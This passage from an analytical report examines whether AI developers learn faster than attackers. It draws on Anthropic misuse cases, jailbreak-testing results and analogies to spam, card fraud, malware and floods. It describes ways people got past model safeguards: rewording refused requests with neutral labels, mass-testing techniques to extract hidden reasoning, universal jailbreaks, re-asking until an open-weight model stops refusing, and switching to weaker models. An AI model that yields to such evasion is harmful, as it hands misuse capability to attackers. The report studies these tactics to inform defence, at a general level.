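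Five cases that Anthropic selected as notable also cannot show what share of such work it detects. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, which gives some idea of how much research of this kind passes through Claude. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had serious harmful uses. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company neither identified the projects nor said how many were worrying. Searching by institution can reveal work that a classifier would not flag, but most of what it found here was harmless, and it would miss anyone without an institution.

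### How far outsiders can check the claims

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because publishing them could expose the scientists to harm. This leaves outsiders with little to investigate. Anthropic did publish web addresses and app names for the fake dating apps, so other companies can look those up. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies are generating panic to show how powerful their models are.

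Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it is not possible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme. Outsiders cannot look up most of this without names.

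Koblentz also gave innocent explanations for the most suspicious details. The pathogens are worth studying because they already threaten public health in parts of the world, and the US military, too, funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Scientists in a blocked country might hide from Anthropic simply to use the best tools available, though hiding could be a sign of a secret programme. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also found the cases compatible with legitimate research.

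Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, found the same cases much more alarming. He called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's own claim is weaker. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution is concerning.

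For the question of transfer, the researchers' intentions matter less than which safeguards worked and which failed. The public has only Anthropic's account of the safeguards too, but several details embarrass the company, which makes them more believable. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an operator who returned within days, or from admitting that Opus 5 wrote an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses for a covert customer. The other AI companies and the authorities that received its findings may also be able to check parts of its account.

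Anthropic's judgements about what its models can do are also hard to check. It distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as capable of the first but not the second, and it later concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, pointed out how much that conclusion depends on tests that require a lot of human work, and outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests.

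One remedy is independent review. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching and publishing the cases, but stressed that both were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Inglesby argues that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. A reviewer with access to confidential records could also check cases like these without exposing the scientists.

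### The case for trusted users

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, in which people must show who they are and where they work before they get access. The same information can help somebody make a vaccine or a weapon. A careful user will not mention a harmful purpose, and some users may not know that their work has one. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. A classifier given only a technical request therefore has to block some useful work or let some dangerous work through. Information about the user and the institution can help to distinguish useful work from dangerous work, and if the company keeps records of conversations, investigators can look for signs of misuse across many requests.

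Anthropic has also tried much stricter content rules. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which also shut out harmless users. Anthropic relaxed the rules in August 2026. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reported that Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and that Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers fuller access. Passing requests to an older model is safer only to the extent that the older model is less useful, and Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application.

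Life scientists can now apply for vetted access to advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Weber also wants to limit such models to trusted researchers. He told Volz that this would keep the models from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea, which he said were still developing prohibited biological weapons.

However, Biopreparat also shows the limits of trusted access. Its scientists had real qualifications and jobs, and many would have sincerely described their work as defensive. Identity checks alone would not have revealed the programme's purpose. Vetted access at one company also does little if other companies offer similar abilities to anyone. The chikungunya platform, for example, sent its customers' requests elsewhere.

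The vetting can also fail. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a serious lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the systems contractors used to give feedback on its models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but for many of them the checks were too weak to stop even someone seeking help with a known weapon. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could review suspicious conversations at the time. When Anthropic later searched the contractors' messages, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses.

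The contractors were not part of a trusted-user programme, but the lapse shows how much such a programme would depend on careful vetting and continued monitoring. Experience with ordinary fraud could help with both. Teams that deal with scammers are used to forged credentials, invented institutions and resold accounts, and a rare attacker might use any of these to gain access. But those teams would find nothing false about a qualified scientist who applies honestly and later decides to cause harm.

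## Whether attackers or defenders learn faster

Premise 4 of the inoculation argument is that defenders gain more from each round of misuse than attackers do. Blocking an attempt gives both sides information, so a developer that bans thousands of scammers may also be teaching the ones who come back.

### What a blocked attempt teaches

A developer that blocks a request gets an example of the attacker's method and facts about the user, such as a payment card, a network address or a set of linked accounts. It can use the example to improve a classifier and the facts to find the rest of a group. When Anthropic finds suspicious reseller accounts, it tries to trace them to one organisation so it can act against all the accounts together.

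When a model refuses a request, the attacker learns where the limit is and which part of the request to change. The Russian operator behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic had Claude score employees' articles, partly on their politics. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources.

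Some attackers search systematically for requests that get past safeguards. Several Chinese AI companies have tried to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. They particularly want Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to protect. One AI laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to learn which would extract this reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The failed requests did the laboratory little harm, although they gave Anthropic a record of what it had tried. If someone tried 12,000 ways of asking about a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic would probably close their account long before they finished.

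Attackers also learn which providers have weaker safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, investigated a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had set up AI tools from several companies. The hacker relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, probably because it was the most permissive. Before Palo Alto Networks contacted OpenAI, OpenAI's systems had already refused some requests and disabled an account that the company believes was linked to the campaign, but the campaign went ahead on another company's model.

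A rare attacker who works alone learns little from other people's bans, but a reseller can pass on what it has learned to its customers. For example, the operator who returned within days of Anthropic's ban sent customers' biology questions to models less likely to refuse. Those customers benefited from the operator's experience without testing any safeguards themselves.

Developers have some control over what they reveal to attackers. An instant refusal shows the attacker which request caused it, whereas a ban that comes a week and several hundred requests later leaves the attacker to guess. But the delay also gives the attacker a week of help. A developer might accept that in order to map a suspected scammer's whole network, but would be unlikely to accept it when somebody seems to be building a weapon. Developers are therefore least able to hide the limit on the most dangerous requests.

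### How bans select careful attackers

Attackers can become harder to catch as a group even if none of them learns anything, because bans remove the careless ones first. Suppose 900 careless and 100 careful people are misusing a model. Each month the developer catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, and nobody new arrives. After six months, about 14 careless and 74 careful people remain, so the careful share has risen from 10% to about 84%.

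| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | Careful share | Share caught in the following month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 10% | 45.5% |
| After three months | 113 | 86 | 43% | 30.5% |

The detection rate has fallen by a third although nobody has changed their behaviour, so a developer might wrongly conclude that attackers had learned to evade its safeguards. The bans have still done a lot of good by removing 787 careless attackers and 14 careful ones. But the developer has studied only those attackers, and a growing share of the remaining ones are careful, which is a problem for the inoculation argument. In reality, new careless users keep arriving, which keeps the detection rate up and the developer's attention on easy cases.

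Figures on computer break-ins fit this pattern. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The median time an intruder went unnoticed was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but in espionage cases it was 122 days. One piece of spy software stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found it, they could no longer tell how the intruders had got in. These figures cover break-ins in general, whether or not the intruder used AI. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) similarly reports that, among criminals who do use AI, most of the evidence on criminal forums comes from unsophisticated users, and the more capable ones leave far fewer traces there.

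AI agents can make mistakes that expose even careful attackers. The hacker in Zhuhai emptied folders after use and limited what one AI tool stored, but the hacker's agent started a file server in the wrong folder. This exposed the whole operation, including passwords for AI services, target lists and records of attacks. Palo Alto Networks points out that this evidence would not have existed if the hacker had done the work by hand.

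### A model of the race

Suppose that attackers share one working method at a time. The developer needs D days to notice and block it, and the attackers then need A days to find another. Each cycle lasts D + A days, and a method is open for D of them:

share of time open = D ÷ (D + A)

If D is 7 and A is 30, a method is open 19% of the time. If AI helps attackers find the next method in 2 days, the share rises to 78%. Because the share depends only on the ratio of D to A, the developer would also have to become 15 times as fast to get back to 19%, blocking each method within about 11 hours. D includes the time before anybody notices the misuse, so a fast update alone may not be enough.

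Harm from scams grows with open time. If scammers find 100 victims on each open day, the fall in A raises the yearly total from about 6,900 to 28,400. A developer that then halves D to 3.5 days spares more than 5,000 people a year, so any improvement in speed reduces harm.

A single catastrophic attack is different because it may need only one opening. With D at 7 and A at 30, an attacker who needs one day of the model's help waits at most 30 days for a method to work and then has plenty of time. If the developer cuts D to 2 days, the open share falls from 19% to 6%, which would prevent most of the scams, but this attacker still gets the day they need. Openings also become slightly more frequent, one every 32 days instead of every 37. To stop this attacker, the developer has to block methods within a day or make them much harder to find.

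An attacker who needs 30 days of help can't finish in one 7-day opening, but can save the answers and continue when the next method appears. If the attacker starts at the beginning of an opening, the work takes 150 days when A is 30 and 38 days when A is 2. The longer delay gives investigators more chances to notice the project and gives the attacker more reasons to abandon it.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, reach a similar conclusion by simulation. They imagine a developer whose safeguards suddenly fail against a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because amateurs need time to turn the model's help into a weapon. A developer that always responds within a month is therefore fast enough, and it can restrict access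 to the model if nothing else works. A month would be too slow if the jailbreak let somebody cause mass harm within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests could do great harm.

The formula also assumes that D is the same for every attacker. Thousands of scammers who share a jailbreak will soon reveal it, but someone who keeps one private and uses it sparingly may be able to use it for months. So a developer could measure a low average D and still fail to block a rare attacker's method for a whole year. Some attackers also prepare a replacement before they need it, which brings A close to zero. Alibaba quickly moved its distillation traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts.

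### Signs that attackers are getting faster

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its tools after they were detected, and people stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Spies have traditionally had to spend time and money on new tools once security companies learned to recognise the old ones. The group's activity fits public reporting on hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic found that it targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Some of its malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, which kept those computers from receiving protections that defenders developed later.

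Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a new detection no longer slows attackers much. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", and its own investigators still found the group. Rebuilding a tool changes the features that security products check, but the group still has to break into mailboxes and copy their contents. Kutscher therefore advises organisations to watch for unusual behaviour instead of relying on lists of known addresses and files.

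Successful methods also spread quickly between attackers. Within ten months of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, every class of actor the company investigated was using AI agents in the same way. One group in Changsha, China, which included two undergraduates, had agents that helped to target about 50 organisations and kept looking for software flaws while the operators were away. A Russian-speaking criminal found an attack method that worked and tried it on about 30 AI companies in four days.

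Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that repairs it. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reported Google's warning that attackers now have AI scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on that flaw without human involvement, which puts anyone who has not yet installed the update at risk. According to Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the median time to repair a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in the report's 2026 edition, and intruders got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches. Kutscher estimates that the average flaw comes under attack 7 days before its repair is available.

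In ordinary computer security, attackers were clearly faster than defenders, and part of that lead predates the recent automation. Not every measure got worse. Organisations discovered 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases themselves, up from 43% the year before. Anthropic found no entirely new technique in the hacking operations it described. Defenders mostly knew how to stop these attacks but had not done so in time, more for lack of staff and money than for lack of learning.

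### What defenders have in their favour

An AI developer runs its model on its own computers, so a new classifier can protect every conversation overnight, without a 43-day wait for customers to install anything. In Clymer and colleagues' work, a hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

A developer also sees many attackers at once. If 1,000 people use the same jailbreak, a mistake by any one of them can reveal it, and the fix then stops the other 999. Attackers can share knowledge too, but a jailbreak that circulates widely is likely to stop working, so anyone with a good one has a reason to keep it secret, which slows other attackers down. Check Point Research found signs of this on criminal forums in early 2026. Users who asked for Claude jailbreaks heard that the easy public ones were gone and that new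 ones were expensive to develop because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts involved. Attackers kept searching, however, and some had started to exploit the way AI agents read their instructions.

Testers' results suggest that developers can raise A considerably. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from the team that tries to break safeguards at AISI, the British institute. For some models, the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The improvement was uneven. In one comparison, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies attributes the gains to developers' engineering work, since more capable models are not generally much harder to jailbreak.

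This is encouraging for defenders but fits poorly with the inoculation argument. The safeguards improved most against biological misuse, of which developers have seen very few cases, and remained weak against some more common kinds. If developers had learned mainly from everyday misuse, one would expect the opposite pattern. They evidently improved the biological safeguards by working on them directly.

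The safeguards also still fail against determined experts. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot and then passed its findings to the company. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had shown near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

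Six or seven hours is a small part of a project that takes months. Clymer and colleagues would also count the time an attacker loses to bans and opening new accounts, which could be much longer if the developer checks identities strictly. So a well-funded developer can probably learn faster than people who share jailbreaks for its model, which supports premise 4. The support is weaker for a patient expert with a private method, who has the time and gives the developer little to learn from.

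### When attackers move to another model

All of this concerns a single developer, but attackers can choose among several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI ran on four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every area tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. Every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers could already defend against.

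The formula shows why one lax developer matters. Suppose two developers' models are each open 19% of the time and a third developer's model is open 78% of the time, independently. All three are closed only 15% of the time (30/37 × 30/37 × 2/9). An attacker who can use any of them therefore has at least one open model 85% of the time, despite what the first two developers have learned.

Nobody can block a method on an open-weight model, so D is infinite and attackers can use the model 100% of the time for whatever it is able to do. Bans give attackers a reason to switch to open-weight models, but reports differ on how many have done so. In early 2026, Check Point Research found criminals of all skill levels experimenting with models on their own computers, mostly with disappointing results. One seller of hacking tools called the effort "more of a burden than something productive". Flashpoint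 (2026), another security company, reported that ready-made criminal AI tools for private computers had become widely available by the first half of the year. In July, ThreatDown counted over 6,000 published models whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those downloads were surely repeats or harmless experiments, and all three companies sell protection against such threats. Lawfare took a middle position in mid-2026, saying that open-weight models could not run a whole hacking campaign on request but made expert hackers faster.

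Cost doesn't stop attackers from switching to open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but repeating the request a few times got around that. Attackers who switch do lose some ability, because open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That hardly matters to a scammer, but the rare attacker who needs the newest abilities has to wait. The lag may be different in biology.

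During that wait, developers can give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. The criminal who attacked some 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Even a four-month lead is almost three times the median repair time of 43 days, so a typical organisation could fix a flaw that the strongest models find before open-weight models find it too. But half of all repairs take longer than 43 days, and the number of urgent flaws is growing. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in a company statement reported by Mancini that defenders would have to use AI agents themselves or risk falling behind.

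This head start, Toner's "adaptation buffer", could be the defenders' greatest advantage against a rare attacker, but it does not depend on minor misuse.

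## What spam, card fraud, malware and floods show

AI misuse has a short history, and nobody has yet had to stop a catastrophic attack that used AI. Spam, card fraud, malware and floods have much longer histories. In each, people improved their defences after repeated attacks or losses, so the records can show whether common harm fell and whether the defences held against rarer, worse events.

### Spam filters

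In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described an email filter that learns from examples. He had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. Some crude rules did well, such as looking for the word "click", which caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

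The statistical filter started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It counted how often each word appeared in the two collections, then estimated the probability that a message containing the word was spam:

p = (b ÷ B) ÷ (b ÷ B + 2g ÷ G)

Here b and g are the word's counts in spam and in legitimate mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two collections. Graham doubled g to make the filter less likely to block legitimate mail. In an invented example, a word that appears 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets a probability of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.005), or about 95%.

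For a new message, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 50% and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ ÷ (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

The filter treats a message as spam if P is above 90%. One of Graham's spam messages contained "madam" (99%) and "shortest" (4.7%). Those two words alone would give a P of 83%, too low to block the message, but the other 13 words raised it to just over 90%.

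The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, although Graham tested it only on personal mail. It also kept up with some of the spammers' tricks. When they replaced a letter with a zero to get past hand-written rules, the filter learned to treat the misspelt word as even stronger evidence of spam than the original. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) credits the method to two papers from 1998. Email providers have since built far more elaborate filters, which still learn from the messages users report, and most people now see little of the bulk spam sent to them.

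A filter can also reduce the amount of spam people send. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million messages. If only 5 in 1,000 messages get through, a spammer has to send about 13 million to get one response, and many would find this unprofitable. A lower success rate is less likely to stop somebody who wants to kill thousands of people, because they aren't trying to make a profit.

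The filter is weaker against messages that look like ordinary mail. Graham assigned a 40% spam probability to any word new to the filter, because spam words tend to be familiar. A message made entirely of new words would therefore get a spam probability of about 0.2%. This is sensible for email, where most unfamiliar messages are harmless, but the filter would also classify a completely new attack as harmless.

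Graham expected spammers to struggle to imitate ordinary mail because most spam is a sales pitch, but fraud aimed at one person does not need one. In CEO fraud, a criminal poses as the head of a company and asks an employee to make a payment. In invoice fraud, the criminal poses as a supplier whose bank details have changed. Both often arrive by email, in messages that may use the same words as a real request.

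Targeted fraud continued after good spam filters arrived, and British banks still recorded losses from it in 2025. But UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that losses from CEO fraud and invoice scams fell that year to their lowest since comparable figures began in 2020. UK Finance, which represents the banks, credits investment in fraud prevention and customer education. These defences can work even when the email reaches its target, because an employee can check the request and a bank can question the payment.

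Meanwhile, criminals made more money from other kinds of deception. The fraud-detection company BioCatch reported that losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs in 2025. It also reported a 140% rise in phishing attempts, based on data from nine British financial institutions. Spam filters greatly reduced a common nuisance, but defenders needed other measures against targeted fraud, and even the worst of that fraud is far from a catastrophe.

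### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip generates a new code for each transaction, which makes copied data almost useless for another purchase.

American card networks gave shops a financial incentive to adopt chips. From October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal became liable for in-person fraud on chip cards, instead of the bank that issued the card. The bank remained liable if both or neither had adopted the technology. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that chips' share of in-person payments by value rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

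The first effects appeared quickly. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), the Federal Reserve published these estimates:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

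Counterfeiting fell from the largest type of card fraud to the second largest, but total losses rose and the overall fraud rate barely changed. Two years of data cannot show how many criminals switched to online fraud because of the chips, since online shopping was growing anyway. But according to the Kansas City Fed, remote fraud rates also rose significantly in many other countries during the 2000s, immediately after they introduced chips.

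Visa (2019) reported that losses from counterfeiting in March 2019 were 87% lower than in September 2015 at American shops that had upgraded, and 62% lower across all American shops. Official figures for debit cards are less encouraging. The table shows counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person payments, combining Hayashi's 2025 figures with a 2026 update from the Kansas City Fed.

| Type of debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
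|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Networks that began with cash machines | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

Visa's figures cover only its own network and stop in 2019, so they do not necessarily conflict with Hayashi's. Part of the rebound may come from criminals who copy a card's stripe with a hidden reader and put the data on a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal cannot read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021. The American system kept accepting the older, weaker stripe after it added the chip. An AI developer does something similar when it protects its newest model well but leaves an older one easier to misuse.

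European regulators then required stronger identity checks for many electronic payments to reduce remote fraud. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. The checks may not be compulsory outside the area, but other differences between domestic and foreign payments may explain some of the gap.

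The EBA (2025) concluded that the checks still work against the fraud they were designed to stop, but that criminals increasingly manipulate customers into making payments themselves. An identity check does little to stop such a payment, because the customer is the one making it. Manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. Total payment fraud rose by 17% that year to €4.2 billion, although it remained about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

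The consumer group Which? suggested that criminals may also be choosing smaller payments to avoid banks' fraud checks. It noted that the amount stolen in Britain without the account holder's consent fell by 5% in 2025, while the number of cases rose by 11%.

Card fraud has no real equivalent of a catastrophic attack, since even enormous losses consist of many small thefts that banks can usually refund. It is a better test of whether defenses against one kind of attack work against another. Chips reduced counterfeiting where shops and banks used them fully, but they did not protect online payments, and identity checks for online payments did not protect customers from manipulation. Each time, defenders had to build something new, even though criminals were still after money and often stole it from the same accounts.

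### Antivirus software and state-made malware

Antivirus software traditionally compares programs and their activity with a database of known malware signatures, which security companies update as they study new reports (MIT Technology Review, *The Antivirus Era Is Over*, 2012). A signature therefore protects most people only after someone has found the malware on another person's computer.

Security companies also use methods that do not need an exact match. Behavioural detection checks for suspicious actions, such as suddenly encrypting a user's files. Reputation systems score unfamiliar files, partly by how many other computers have them. Both methods can catch new malware, but they can also flag harmless new software, so companies can't make them too sensitive.

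These defences have had some success against common crime. BioCatch and its partner Nasdaq Verafin wrote in the UK Finance report that malware had declined as a method of fraud, because criminals now exploit human behaviour more than technical flaws. Antivirus software may be one reason for the decline, but phones and operating systems have also become harder to infect.

The same defences failed against Stuxnet, malware that targeted the computers operating Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It went undetected for over a year, even though it infected more than 100,000 other computers. Flame, a spying tool found mainly in the Middle East, went undetected for at least two years.

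In *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame* (2012), Mikko Hypponen, the chief research officer of the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, described how his company missed the Flame malware. After Iran's computer emergency team sent him a sample, F-Secure searched its archive and found samples it had received in 2010 and 2011. Its automated systems had collected them but never marked them for closer study. Hypponen wrote, "We were out of our league, in our own game," and called this a failure for F-Secure and for the whole antivirus industry.

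Ordinary criminals often scramble their code to hide it from antivirus software, so defenders learned to treat scrambled code as suspicious. The makers of Stuxnet and a related tool, Duqu, instead gave their malware digital signatures that made it look like trusted software. Flame used standard components that made it resemble a business database. Hypponen believed that the attackers had also tested their malware against all the leading antivirus products, which anyone could buy, before releasing it.

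This is close to the failure that critics of the inoculation argument predict for AI. Defenders had learned from years of work on common malware which signs to look for, and a rare attacker succeeded partly by not showing them. Hypponen concluded that consumer antivirus products could protect people against banking malware and email worms, but only poorly against targeted malware from a well-funded state.

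One detail of the Stuxnet case gives the inoculation argument some support. Stuxnet exploited a flaw that less serious malware had already used, though nobody noticed at the time. If defenders had studied the earlier malware properly, they might have repaired the flaw before Stuxnet could use it.

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before the public knows about it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș measured how long such flaws stay secret. They took flaws that were already public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched for those files in records of downloads to 11 million computers between 2008 and 2012. If a file appeared in the records before the flaw it exploited became public, it had been used in a zero-day attack.

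"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identifies 18 software flaws that attackers exploited before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. These are minimum estimates, because some attacks may have begun before the records did.

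Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used to attack fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and eight of them to attack three or fewer. Small attacks give defenders few chances to notice them, but large attacks can stay hidden too. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 computers over more than two months without being detected. The method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec, an antivirus company, already knew about, partly because some malware changes its files with each copy. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes later RAND Corporation research on more than 200 flaws, which also concluded that flaws can remain undetected for years.

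Once a flaw became public, other attackers rushed to use it, and the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Antivirus software with current signatures could usually detect these later attacks, so what defenders learned from a rare, skilled attack protected many people from common criminals. The inoculation argument requires that lessons from common attacks also protect against rare, skilled ones, and the antivirus record contains much less evidence of that.

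### Floods and droughts

Floods do not adapt to evade defences, so they are a simpler test of whether people learn from experience. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compared 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart.

For each pair, the researchers judged how the damage had changed, counting deaths in floods, financial losses, disruption and other harm. They also judged changes in three causes of damage. Hazard is the severity of the event, exposure is how many people and how much property are in its path, and vulnerability is how easily the event can harm them. Levees can reduce the hazard, planning rules can reduce exposure, and early warnings can reduce vulnerability.

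Most places had learned from the first event. Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs. Damage fell in 20 pairs and rose in 13. In ten of the 20, the second event was also milder, so learning may explain only part of the drop in damage. Eight other pairs give better evidence of learning, because the second event was about as severe as the first but did less damage. Vulnerability had fallen in all eight, although in five of them fewer people or less property was also exposed.

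The results were worse when the second event was more severe:

| Severity of the second event | Pairs | Damage fell | Damage did not change | Damage rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat greater | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much greater | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Kreibich and colleagues call the seven much more severe events unprecedented, because local people had probably never experienced anything similar. In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and caused about €66 million of direct damage, compared with €6 million in a flood a few years earlier. Rainfall like that of the earlier flood was expected about once in 24 years, and rainfall like that of 2014 about once in 135 years. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam and prepared measures to reduce water use, but the next drought lasted four years and nearly emptied the city's reserves.

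A more severe event would probably do more damage even if people had learned a lot. Malmö might have suffered still more without its earlier experience, so learning may have helped in these cases, but not enough to make up for the greater severity.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Levees, sewers and reservoirs work up to their design limit, then quickly become ineffective. Governments also tend to act after a disaster, and people judge the danger largely by what they have experienced. Protection can even increase the damage from an extreme flood, because a levee that stops ordinary floods encourages people to build behind it. Similarly, good results against scams could increase the harm from AI if they persuaded a developer to release more dangerous abilities.

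Two places did lose less in a later, more severe flood than in an earlier one. Barcelona's flood damage fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, even though the later storm brought more rain. Along the Danube in Germany and Austria, damage fell from €4 billion in 2002 to €2.32 billion in 2013. Between the floods, governments in both places had reorganised their emergency services, improved their warnings and spent heavily on protection. Barcelona spent about €136 million on drains and other structures alone. That is more than four times the drop in damage between its two floods, although the structures will also help in later floods.

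In both successes, the second event was only somewhat more severe than the first. The sample is also small, and the researchers' ratings required some judgement. Still, learning from floods should be easier than learning from rare attackers who use AI, because the second flood is the same kind of event in the same place, and nobody is trying to defeat the defences.

### What carries over to AI misuse

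Spam filters and fraud checks improve quickly because their failures are frequent, visible and tolerable. Malware defenses and flood defenses each lack at least one of these advantages.

| Threat | How defenders learn of a failure | Cost of one failure | Time until the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | A reader reports the message | A few seconds of the reader's time | Almost none |
| Card fraud | The customer notices a payment | Usually a loss that the bank can refund | Almost none |
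| State-made malware | An investigator finds it, perhaps years later | Stolen secrets or damaged equipment | Unknown |
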